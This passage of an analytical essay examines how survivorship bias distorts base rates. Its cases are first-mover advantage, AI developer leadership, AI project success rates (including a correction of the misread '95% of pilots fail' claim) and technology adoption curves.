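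A ten-year survival rate of 66% is compatible with Golder and Tellis's finding that 53% of pioneers survived, since many of their categories were much older than ten years. But the industrial data also leave out failures, because they cover only markets that lasted at least ten years and exclude most companies that sold only locally.

The result may not hold for radically new products. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation, separated "really new" industrial products from incremental innovations. The 184 pioneers of incremental products had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers, but the 55 pioneers of really new products did no better than 101 early followers. However, *Creating and Surviving in New Industries* (2004) found that in US industries created over about a century, companies that entered before the number of firms began to rise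 sharply survived at higher rates than later entrants.

Leaving out failures can even hide part of a pioneer's advantage over its followers. In PIMS, industrial pioneers had an average market share of 29%, about 1.4 times the 21% of early followers. If those were the shares of survivors, and 66% of pioneers and 48% of followers survived, then counting failures as zero would lower the averages to 19% and 10%, and pioneers would have 1.9 times as much. These figures come from different samples, so the calculation only illustrates how a survivors-only study can greatly overstate a pioneer's likely market share without overstating its advantage over followers.

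This may help explain a result that seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) found little evidence that leaving out failed companies affected whether a test found an advantage for early entrants. But tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used other measures, such as profit or survival. The data suggest that tests using none of the disputed methods would find an advantage no more often than chance.

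### A worse strategy can look better among survivors

Leaving failed companies out of the data matters most when one strategy fails much more often than another. In the earlier example of bold and cautious companies, both strategies had the same average result, but the bold one looked better among survivors. A risky strategy can look better among survivors even if its average result is worse.

Suppose 100 companies rush to launch first, each in a different market, and another 100 wait until their product is ready.

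| | Rush to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that survive | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average market share of survivors | 25% | 15% |
| Average market share of all 100, counting failures as zero | 7.5% | 12% |

An analyst who studies only the 110 survivors sees that the companies that rushed have much larger market shares, and may advise others to rush. A company that follows this advice lowers its expected market share from 12% to 7.5%. Rushing would be the better strategy only if more than 48% of the companies that tried it survived, since 0.48 × 25% = 12%. The analyst can't calculate the survival rate of companies that rushed from the survivors' market shares.

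In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell applies this reasoning to management advice. For example, concentrating resources can look better than spreading them when only surviving organisations are compared, and books and the business press make this worse by focusing on successes. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as persistent and good at persuading sceptics to support them. Denrell realised that people also need these traits to "fail spectacularly", because someone who gives up early or cannot raise money will not lose much.

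The argument doesn't show that going first is a bad strategy. In the industrial-goods data, pioneers survived more often than early followers, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented example. An analyst has to count the failures in each group to know which case applies.

### Has the lead changed among AI developers?

In the 2022 tests by Liang and colleagues, which supplied the earlier list of language-model start-ups, OpenAI had the most accurate model, followed by a joint model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and then one from Anthropic. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, breaking OpenAI's record of 169. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model had roughly tied with Anthropic's.

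So OpenAI was still ahead in early November, behind a few days later and roughly level by the middle of the month. Google also makes some of the strongest models of late 2026, but the 2022 tests are a poor guide to where it started because Liang and colleagues could not test PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time.

The 2022 tests covered 12 organisations but provide only one case of a leader keeping or losing its position. They also measured what models could do, whereas Golder and Tellis measured market share, and the company with the best model may not have the most customers.

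Four years is also too short to show that a lead will last. Assuming a steady rate of loss, 79% of leaders would still lead after four years when half lose their position within 12 years, and 95% would when that takes 52 years. OpenAI's strong position in 2026 is therefore compatible with either rate.

The choice of reference class makes a large difference to a longer forecast. OpenAI was the first of the four start-ups on the 2022 list to build a large model. Golder and Tellis's figures suggest an 11% chance that it will lead in the long run if it counts as a pioneer, and a 53% chance if it counts as an early leader. The higher figure fits better if the market was already growing quickly in 2022, but nobody could be sure of that at the time.

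Whether a developer survives needs a separate forecast from whether it keeps its lead. Cohere was still independent in May 2026 although it does not make the strongest models, and a developer with the best model could still be acquired.

Past product categories may also be a poor guide to more advanced AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader turn a temporary advantage into lasting economic dominance. If so, base rates from razors and copying machines would understate how long the leader stays ahead.

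## What share of AI projects reach lasting use?

About a third of the commercial AI systems in a sample from 1987 were still thriving five years later. Recent surveys cover much shorter periods, but one from late 2024 suggests that the average company scraps nearly half of its AI trials before they go into production. The better-known claim that 95% of AI pilots fail is based on a misreading of a small study from 2025.

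### Expert systems from 1987 to 1992

Expert systems, which applied rules drawn from human specialists to narrow problems, were among the first forms of AI that companies sold and used. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace a subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

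If the systems had dropped out at a steady rate, that rate would have been about 20% a year. Gill's abstract does not give the number of systems, but if there were 100, a share of one-third would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Like the 2022 list of language-model developers, the catalogue dates from before the outcomes were known, but it is not a true founding cohort. Companies had built these systems in the early and mid-1980s, and a project that never worked well enough to use was unlikely to appear in a catalogue of commercial applications. If only half of all projects reached the catalogue, about one-sixth of the total would still have been thriving in 1992. The telephone survey probably missed some cases too, since closed companies could not answer. Both omissions make the survival rate look higher than it was.

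Gill found that the main reasons systems were short-lived were managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, nobody planned the move from development to maintenance, or priorities changed. Most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a case of this kind at Mary Kay Cosmetics. Staff from marketing, chemistry, purchasing and other departments used to spend six weeks or more choosing the packaging for a new product. University students built an expert system with just over 40 rules for $11,000, and it cut about four weeks from the process. None of the products developed with it had a reported packaging flaw, and the team soon met only to approve its recommendations. But the company had trained nobody to maintain the system. The director who championed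 it left, the team could not add the new rules it needed, and the company went back to its old meetings. A survey would have counted this project as a success or a failure depending on when it was taken.

More recent evidence also points to management. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) describes a RAND study of why AI projects fail, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. Of those in industry, 84% named leadership problems as the main cause. Engineers may be quicker to blame managers than their own models, so this is weaker evidence than Gill's follow-up of individual systems. If management is still the main cause of failure, better AI models may increase the share of projects that work more than the share that last.

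### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, an August article in the business magazine Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and a pilot is a limited trial in real working conditions. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

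The report's central chart covers organisations, not pilots. It shows that 60% of them had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The other 95% therefore consists of three groups:

- 40% had never investigated such a tool.
- 40% had investigated one but had not run a pilot.
- 15% had run a pilot without reaching the report's standard of success.

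Only the last group had a pilot that could have failed. Among the organisations that ran pilots, a quarter (5 out of 20) succeeded. Wiblin (2026) makes this correction in an episode for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and blames the report as well as the press. Challapally and colleagues themselves describe the result as a 95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions. Elsewhere they apply the 5% to pilots and tools, although the chart counts neither.

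However, the share of organisations with a successful pilot can be higher than the share of pilots that succeed, because an organisation that ran several pilots needed only one success to count. If each ran five, and every pilot had the same independent chance of success, a 5.6% chance would be enough for a quarter of organisations to have at least one success (1 − 0.944⁵ ≈ 0.25). The headline could therefore be roughly right about pilots by accident. If each organisation ran only one pilot, the failure rate would be 75%. The researchers' interview questions included how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it had since deployed at scale. The totals could have settled what share of pilots failed, but the report does not give them.

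The sample is also very small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They base the chart on interviews and warn that sample sizes vary by category. Wiblin infers that the 5% represents two or three organisations. If three of about ten organisations with pilots succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 65%.

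To count as a success, a tool must have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, according to a note to the chart. This is a demanding standard, since a tool that staff use every day without a marked effect would not count, but the only evidence required is that users or executives had remarked on the effect. The report's appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and states that the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot.

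Six months may be too short to judge a pilot. Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days. A large company's pilot could therefore be on course to succeed but be counted as a failure rather than as right-censored. They acknowledge that this could understate success.

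The report also states that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the headline, because any mixture of the two rates is at least 33%, well above 5% and also above 25%. "Deployment" may be an easier test than "successfully implemented". Or the percentages may not be success rates, since the accompanying table labels them as shares of deployments and they add up to almost 100%. On that reading, two-thirds of the deployed tools came from partnerships, and the figures don't measure how often partnerships succeed.

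In the same chart, general-purpose chatbots went from pilot to implementation much more often than task-specific tools. Half of the organisations had piloted a chatbot and 40% had implemented one, or four out of five of those that ran a pilot. But the strict definition of success applies only to task-specific tools, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Wiblin argues that a 25% success rate is impressive for pilots that ran on the AI models of 2024. He also points out that all four people behind the report were developing or selling AI agent technology of the kind it recommends. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the report's definitions, but it does not make the interview results wrong. The age of the models matters more to a forecaster, because the research ended in June 2025 and its rates may not apply to pilots that use the far more capable models of late 2026.

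The error has been repeated since it was corrected. Wiblin notes that Estrada's article gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 survey replies, two to three times the real numbers. *The Deployment Wall* (July 2026), a research paper, repeats both the inflated sample and the claim about 95% of pilots. Fortune (2025) made a different mistake, reporting that fewer than 20% of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage. In the original, 20% is the share of organisations that reached that stage.

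### 42% of companies is not 42% of projects

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. This figure is often misreported as the share of AI projects that companies abandon. The average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials of whether an idea works.

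The two figures measure different things. Suppose 42% of companies scrap three-quarters of their trials and the other 58% scrap one-quarter. The average company then scraps 0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 25%, or 46%. Other combinations would give the same two figures, and neither figure can be worked out from the other.

The rise from 17% to 42% can also exaggerate how much has changed, because it depends on how many companies cross the mark of scrapping half their trials. If a quarter of companies went from scrapping 45% of their trials to scrapping 55%, the share that scrapped most of them would rise by 25 percentage points, as it did in the survey, but the average share of trials scrapped per company would rise by only 2.5 points. S&P Global does report that the share of projects scrapped increased markedly.

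The 46% is more useful for forecasting a single trial, but it has three limitations. First, it is an average of companies' rates, which can differ from the share of all trials scrapped. If one company scraps 72 of 90 trials and another scraps one of ten, the average of their rates is 45%, but 73% of all their trials are scrapped. Second, the survey put the question only to people whose organisations had AI in production or in a proof of concept, which excluded companies that had given up on AI altogether. Third, the respondents, 1,006 managers and professionals in North America and Europe, answered "to the best of your knowledge" rather than from project records.

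Even the end point differs between S&P Global's accounts. An earlier summary, S&P Global (2025), describes the 46% as projects scrapped between proof of concept and "broad adoption". A tool that one department uses every day has reached production but not broad adoption. The survey question was about production, so that is the safer reading.

### RAND's "more than 80%" and Gartner's 85%

Articles often attribute to RAND, the US research organisation, the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. ITPro more carefully calls it research that RAND cited, and adds that the rate is supposedly twice that of other technology projects. RAND itself contributed 65 interviews about the causes of failure. These interviews can't show how common failure is, because the interviewees were chosen to explain failures, yet *The Deployment Wall* lists them beside the statement that most AI projects never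 reach production.

The "more than 80%" figure probably comes from a newsletter, *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022). It mentions "a slew of recent surveys" in which business leaders put the failure rate at between 83% and 92%, but does not name the surveys or define failure. The newsletter is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company sells software intended to make AI projects pay off and who had written a book, *Why A.I. is A Waste of Money*. The figure is not usable as a base rate because it has no starting point, deadline or test of success.

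The similar claim that 85% of AI projects fail comes from a 2018 press release by Gartner, a technology research firm, according to *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (2025). In it, Gartner forecast that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of biased data, flawed algorithms or the teams that managed them. A project can produce some erroneous results and remain in use for years. A reader's comment below the article cites a newer Gartner forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of "agentic" AI projects (those in which AI carries out tasks with some independence) by the end of 2027. That date is still a year away, so this figure isn't an observed rate either.

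### Surveys from 2026

Three large surveys from 2026 count different things, although they appear to measure the same thing. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports S&P Global's latest survey of organisations that have invested in AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

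| Source | Unit counted | Starting point | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Organisations | Any organisation above the revenue threshold | Has scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in its approach | 22% |
| De Lima and colleagues | AI initiatives, by respondents' estimates | Launch within the past year | Live and delivering value | 37% |
| De Lima and colleagues | AI initiatives, by respondents' estimates | Launch within the past year | On track for a positive return within 12 months | 46% |
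| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations | Regular use of AI in at least one business function | Is at least starting to scale AI across the organisation | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations | Took part in the survey | Attributes any operating profit to AI | 37% |

Only the S&P Global survey counts projects. Gartner and McKinsey count organisations, so one that drops 19 of its 20 AI trials and rolls out the last one everywhere would count as a success. McKinsey's 44% is twice Gartner's 22% partly because McKinsey leaves out organisations that don't currently use AI. The share of McKinsey's group that was only experimenting fell from 32% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, but this doesn't prove that the experimenters moved beyond experimenting, since any that stopped using AI would have left the group.

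De Lima and colleagues note that many of the initiatives that aren't live are still in development or only partly deployed, so the 37% that are live don't imply a 63% failure rate. If companies launch initiatives evenly through the year and each takes six months to go live, at most half could be live at the time of the survey. A result of 37% would then mean that about three-quarters of those with enough time had gone live. The 46% is a forecast by the people running the projects, who are prone to the planning fallacy. It is unrelated to the 46% of trials that companies scrapped in the earlier S&P Global survey.

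Gartner also reports that "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. It defines these companies partly by whether they track returns and drop or cut back weak projects. Dropping weak projects could by itself produce a high rate if the dropped projects aren't counted. Suppose two companies each try 100 ideas, 32 of which would pay off. One continues all 100 and reports a 32% success rate. The other stops 60 of the weak ones early and reports 32 successes among the remaining 40, or 80%. The second company wasted less money, but its ideas were no better. If the 81% leaves out dropped projects in the same way, it is a rate for survivors and would be too high for a project at the idea stage.

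### From idea to lasting use

No single study follows AI projects from idea to lasting use. The table combines three of the rates above to show how much the share depends on the starting point.

| Stage reached | Share that get there from the previous stage | Left from 100 ideas | Chance of lasting use from this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea under investigation | Not applicable | 100 | 6% |
| Pilot or proof of concept | 33% (Challapally and colleagues) | 33 | 18% |
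| Production | 54% (S&P Global) | 18 | 33% |
| Still thriving five years later | About 33% (Gill) | 6 | Already reached |

Of the 100 ideas investigated, those that reach production are more than five times as likely to reach lasting use as the full 100. The rates themselves are much less certain than the rise from stage to stage. The 33% for reaching a pilot is the share of organisations investigating task-specific tools that went on to pilot one. An organisation may consider a dozen ideas for every one it pilots, so the rate for a single idea is probably lower. The last step assumes that today's AI tools last as long as the expert systems of the 1980s. Under the NANDA report's stricter test, which requires a marked effect on productivity or profit, about eight of the 100 ideas would pass the third stage instead of 18.

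A survey that reaches people late in this process will find much higher success rates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners who were actively building AI agents. Of the 111 who reported a stage of development, 82% said their systems were in production or in a pilot. The sample was unlikely to include people whose projects had ended and who had moved on to other work. The 82% also includes pilots, many of which go no further.

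Whether individual workers keep using AI is a separate question. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites ActivTrak data on more than 120,000 workers. ActivTrak sells software that monitors how employees spend their time. From one quarter to the next, 82% of AI users kept using it. If the same share dropped out every quarter, 45% would remain after a year. The true figure is probably higher, because casual users tend to leave first. Only about 2% of users reached the point where AI was consistently part of their work. A company could therefore pay for a tool for years, and count it as deployed, while most of its staff barely used it.

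### Lists of discontinued AI products

Press articles that list abandoned AI products leave out those still in use, just as SimpleClosure's records leave out start-ups that survived. The share abandoned can't be calculated without the number of launches, since fifty discontinued products would be half of 100 launches but 1% of 5,000. The lists also favour famous products from large companies over systems like Mary Kay's packaging system, which nobody outside the company would have noticed falling out of use.

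Larger collections of failures have the same limitation. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) drew on a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalists. The researchers selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's own failure had caused harm, and used them to classify how AI fails. These cases make up about 35% of the database, but it covers only reported controversies, so that figure is not a failure rate for AI systems. Many of the products involved may also have stayed on sale, so the cases don't show how many projects ended.

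Judging AI projects from such lists would introduce failure bias. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need a founding cohort of products, and would need to separate the products a company closed from those it merged into another product or replaced with a better version.

### When stopping a trial is sensible

A high rate of abandoned trials can be a sign of good management. In an interview in Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, a data scientist at a drug company argues that a model that never reaches production is not necessarily a failed project. The interviewee says that more than 80% of vaccines fail in development and nobody complains, because that is how science works.

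A company can profit while scrapping most of its trials if a trial costs much less than a full rollout. Suppose a trial costs $50,000 and reveals whether a tool works, a rollout costs $1 million, a working tool is worth $3 million, and one idea in five works. A company that rolled out every idea untested would lose an average of $400,000 per idea (0.2 × $3 million − $1 million). A company that tests every idea and rolls out only those that work gains an average of $350,000 per idea (0.2 × $2 million − $50,000), even though it scraps 80% of its trials. It would still break even if only one idea in 40 worked and it scrapped 97.5% of its trials.

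Companies also stop trials because a better option has appeared. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. When a pilot ends for that reason, the supplier loses a customer, but the customer may still be using AI for the same task.

Some abandoned trials waste resources or end useful projects. In S&P Global's survey, respondents who reported above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name staff resistance as a concern. They were also less likely than those with below-average rates to consider whether they had suitable data when choosing projects (42% against 54%). Some of their trials may have been poor choices. Others may have resembled Mary Kay's expert system, which the company lost because nobody could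 update it, not because it had stopped being useful.

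## Do technology adoption curves leave out the technologies that failed?

Charts of how quickly households took up electricity, telephones or smartphones leave out the technologies that few households ever bought. These charts can help forecast how fast a successful technology will spread, but not whether a new one will succeed. For that, a forecaster needs lists from past years of the technologies that looked promising then. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) traced technologies from one such series of lists and estimated that only about a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use.

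### The S-shaped curve

The share of people using a successful technology tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as fewer people remain who might still adopt it. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate. The midpoint, t₀, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, derive the curve from an equation for the growth in adoption at each moment, A′(t):

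A′(t) = k × A(t) × (1 − A(t)/L)

When few people use the technology, the term in brackets is close to one, and adoption grows exponentially at rate k. As adoption nears the ceiling, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

With a ceiling of 80% of households, a growth rate k of 0.4 a year and a midpoint in year 12, adoption is 0.7% at the start, 7% in year 6, 40% in year 12 and 77% in year 20. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes 4.4/k years, or 11 years here.

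The formula has no term for the chance that a technology fails. An analyst who fits it to the telephone will find a high ceiling because the telephone succeeded. Sometimes analysts assume the ceiling instead of estimating it. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the total number of passenger cars. That may be sensible for electric cars, but it presumes they will take over, so the curve can only show when.

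A high growth rate doesn't imply wide use either, because k measures how fast a technology approaches its own ceiling. With k at 0.4, a technology with a 90% ceiling and one with a 9% ceiling both take 11 years to go from a tenth of their ceiling to nine-tenths. In that time the first gains 72 percentage points and the second 7.2. For this reason, *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) measures speed as the percentage points gained per year between two fixed levels of adoption.

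A technology's chance of success changes as it spreads. Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies eventually reach 80% of households, and the rest stall at various levels.

| Adoption level passed | Technologies that get this far | Share of them that reach 80% of households |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 20% |
| 1% of households | 40 | 50% |
| 10% of households | 25 | 80% |
| 25% of households | 22 | 91% |

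This is conditional survival, measured by adoption instead of age. The curve for successful technologies is a reasonable guide for a technology that a quarter of households already use, but it describes what happens to only a fifth of those that have just launched.

### Why researchers study the successes

Everett Rogers, a leading scholar of how innovations spread, criticised the field in the 1980s for a "pro-innovation bias". Researchers tended to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, and quickly, so they paid little attention to innovations that people rejected or stopped using.

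Rogers thought the bias had several sources. Agencies that promoted an innovation often paid for the research on it. Successful innovations leave a record of who adopted them and when, while failed ones leave few traces. Researchers who could choose their subject usually picked a fast-spreading innovation because it seemed more noteworthy. The field also began with a famous 1943 study of how hybrid corn spread among Iowa farmers. The corn was highly profitable for them, and Rogers suspected that a less attractive innovation would have set a better example for later research. After more than 3,000 publications, researchers still knew much more about adoption than about rejection.

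Rogers's remedies included collecting data while an innovation is still spreading, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and comparing a success with a failure in the same population. Rogers suggested seat belts as a possible failure, since their use in the United States had levelled off at 20–25%. Use rose far above that level after states made seat belts compulsory, so a technology that has stalled may be a right-censored case rather than a failure.

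### Early data rarely reveal the ceiling

Collecting data early avoids the bias towards successes but makes the ceiling, the eventual number of adopters, hard to estimate. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) tested this in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* using the Bass model, an S-shaped curve that separates people who adopt independently from those who imitate others. They fitted the model to 12 innovations, then re-estimated it as they added later data. On average, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters. At that ratio, it would rise by about 40% each time the observed number doubled.

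The fitted ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, as if the innovation had almost finished spreading. Van den Bulte and Lilien also ran simulations in which they knew the true ceiling. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the estimate could be 20% too low even though the model was correct. Making the model more flexible made the estimates drift more in a test on six innovations.

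Two logistic curves, both with a growth rate of 0.4, show why. The first is the earlier example, with a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint in year 12. The second has a ceiling of 20% and a midpoint halfway through year eight.

| Year | Adoption with an 80% ceiling | Adoption with a 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| 12 | 40% | 16% |
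| 20 | 77% | 20% |

In year four the curves are 0.3 percentage points apart. A survey of 1,000 households has a margin of error of about one point at that level of adoption, which is too large to distinguish the curves, although one technology will end up with four times as many users.

More precise surveys would not always solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Even perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. Early data could be similarly uninformative if the first people to adopt a technology are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, since the data would describe only them.

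Early estimates of the adoption ceiling are not always too low. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) recalculated a forecast for home solar panels after removing the most recent months of data. The estimates stabilized only when the data extended past the peak in new adoption, and the error was in the opposite direction from the error in an earlier study. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the direction of the error depends on whether the curve is skewed. Still, low estimates are common enough that *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

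A forecaster can therefore be too optimistic about whether a technology will succeed, because the precedents are all successes. The forecaster can also be too pessimistic about how far the technology will spread if it succeeds.

### Technologies on Gartner's hype cycles

Since the 1990s, Gartner has published "hype cycles", which it describes as showing how mature and widely adopted each technology is. On the curve, a technology climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovers along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". The curve has no branch for technologies that stay in the trough, although Gartner labels some entries "obsolete before plateau".

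Gartner's hype cycle charts are dated, so an analyst can check what became of every technology on an old one. The investor Michael Mullany did this in 2016 for 20 years of charts. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the cycle. In Mullany's view, people believe that it does partly because successful technologies are easier to remember.

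The Economist extended this work in 2024. It estimated that a fifth of technologies completed the whole cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again. Railways and the internet recovered from their crashes, while carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers had yet to do so. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a crash.

The "fifth" counts only technologies that fell into the trough, recovered and became widely used, so the overall success rate could be higher. If four in ten technologies that fall into the trough recover, and all of those become widely used, then about half of all technologies must fall in. Of every 100 technologies, 20 would recover and 30 would not. Some of the 50 that never fell in, like cloud computing, also became widely used, but the article does not give their number. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere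 between 20% and 70%.

The lists are not true founding cohorts. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner positions a technology using stock-market activity, media coverage and enquiries from clients. An invention that never attracted such attention is unlikely to appear, so a success rate calculated from the lists would be too high for an idea still in the laboratory. Other technologies enter late, which also inflates the rate. Smartphones, for example, were already on the slope of enlightenment when they appeared on the 2006 chart.

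Right censoring has the opposite effect, because it can make failures look more common than they are. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. A technology that entered the trough in 2018 could still recover, so the six in ten that "never" rise again may include some that have not had enough time. Interest in AI, for example, surged in the 1960s and collapsed in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, so an analyst who stopped counting in 2000 would have classed AI as a failure.

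Entries also change their meaning. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services were on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and back in the trough a year later. Gartner explained that many new services based on generative AI had come to market. The same label now covered different products. An entry can also disappear from the next chart because the technology failed, became too ordinary to mention or acquired a new name. An analyst has to count these competing outcomes separately.

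The biggest problem is that Gartner's charts track expectations rather than use. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from "vibe-based data". A better test would use the old charts only to choose the technologies, then measure how many people or companies used each one ten years later.

### MIT Technology Review's breakthrough lists

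Since 2001, MIT Technology Review has published lists of ten "breakthrough technologies", normally once a year. The lists avoid one weakness of the hype cycle, because a technology cannot drop off a list already in print. By 2025 they contained 240 picks. If 30% had succeeded, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, far smaller than for the four start-ups on the 2022 list of language-model developers.

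Nobody appears to have counted the failures on the magazine's lists. *Techno-optimism and the flop* (Duarte and Zhang, 2025) notes that the magazine reassessed its first list and urges it to examine the failures on the others. The paper gives examples of failures but no totals. An editorial in the magazine returned to the subject in January 2026. According to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban studies department (DUSP), the editorial discusses why some of the breakthroughs failed and grew out of a course at MIT.

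The examples show how much a count would depend on the definition of success. The 2015 list included Project Loon, which aimed to bring the internet to remote areas until Google shut it down in 2021. Duarte and Zhang point out that other companies, notably Starlink, have since pursued the same goal with a different technology. Loon therefore counts as a failure when forecasting whether a particular technology will last, but not when forecasting whether remote areas will get internet access. Facebook's Timeline, from the 2012 list, had a large effect for a short time, so whether it counts as a success depends on when one checks. Natural language processing, from the 2001 list, later became a foundation for other breakthroughs.

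The picks may also overlap. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that science magazines, including *Issues* itself, forecast much the same technologies each year under different names. Suppose the lists cover ten technologies. The two that succeed appear once each, and the eight that fail appear three times each under different names. The lists then have 26 entries and two successes, so the success rate is 8% instead of 20%. Repeating only the successes would raise the rate instead.

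Even an accurate count would apply only to the kind of technology the editors choose. MIT Technology Review's *Other People’s Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) explains that the magazine picks specific technologies, while a McKinsey list from the same year included broad trends such as the mobile internet and the cloud. A broad trend probably has a better chance of success, because it can succeed through any of several products. Duarte and Zhang also want the magazine to keep choosing bold ideas that may well fail. The more of these the editors choose, the lower the list's success rate will be, regardless of how often new technologies in general succeed.

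### Generative AI and new AI products

When The Economist examined the hype cycle in 2024, AI looked as though it might be heading for the trough. Census Bureau data showed that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, and among computing and publishing firms the share was above 60%, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Some of the increase may reflect a difference in measurement, since the 2024 figure covered only AI used to produce goods and services.

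AI use is more common among workers, but often infrequent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day.

These figures cover all kinds of AI, but generative AI has clearly passed the stage at which a technology can disappear because hardly anyone has tried it. The adoption curves of earlier successful technologies are a reasonable reference class for its further spread. A forecaster still has to choose a measure of adoption, because occasional use and daily use probably have different ceilings, both unknown.

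Forecasts based on the Census figures depend heavily on the assumed ceiling. If the figures are comparable and business use follows a logistic curve, a curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 40% can both pass through 5.1% in mid-2024 and 25% in late 2026. By late 2028, business use would be about 60% with the higher ceiling and 37% with the lower one. The high share among computing and publishing firms does not establish which ceiling is right, because these firms may be enthusiasts whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of restaurants or builders.

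New AI product categories need a different base rate from established technologies. Gartner's latest hype cycle for AI reports that organisations are adopting AI agents, "physical AI" (such as AI that controls robots) and "agentic commerce" (in which AI agents buy and sell) at an increasing pace. Gartner's *VMware Private AI* (2024) lists quantum AI, embodied AI and sovereign AI as the new entries for 2024. Forecasters should compare such a category with everything that entered similar lists at the same stage, including entries that soon vanished. Comparing it with generative AI, smartphones or the internet means choosing precedents because they succeeded. In the invented example of 100 technologies, the chance is 91% for a technology that a quarter of households use, but 20% for a new one.

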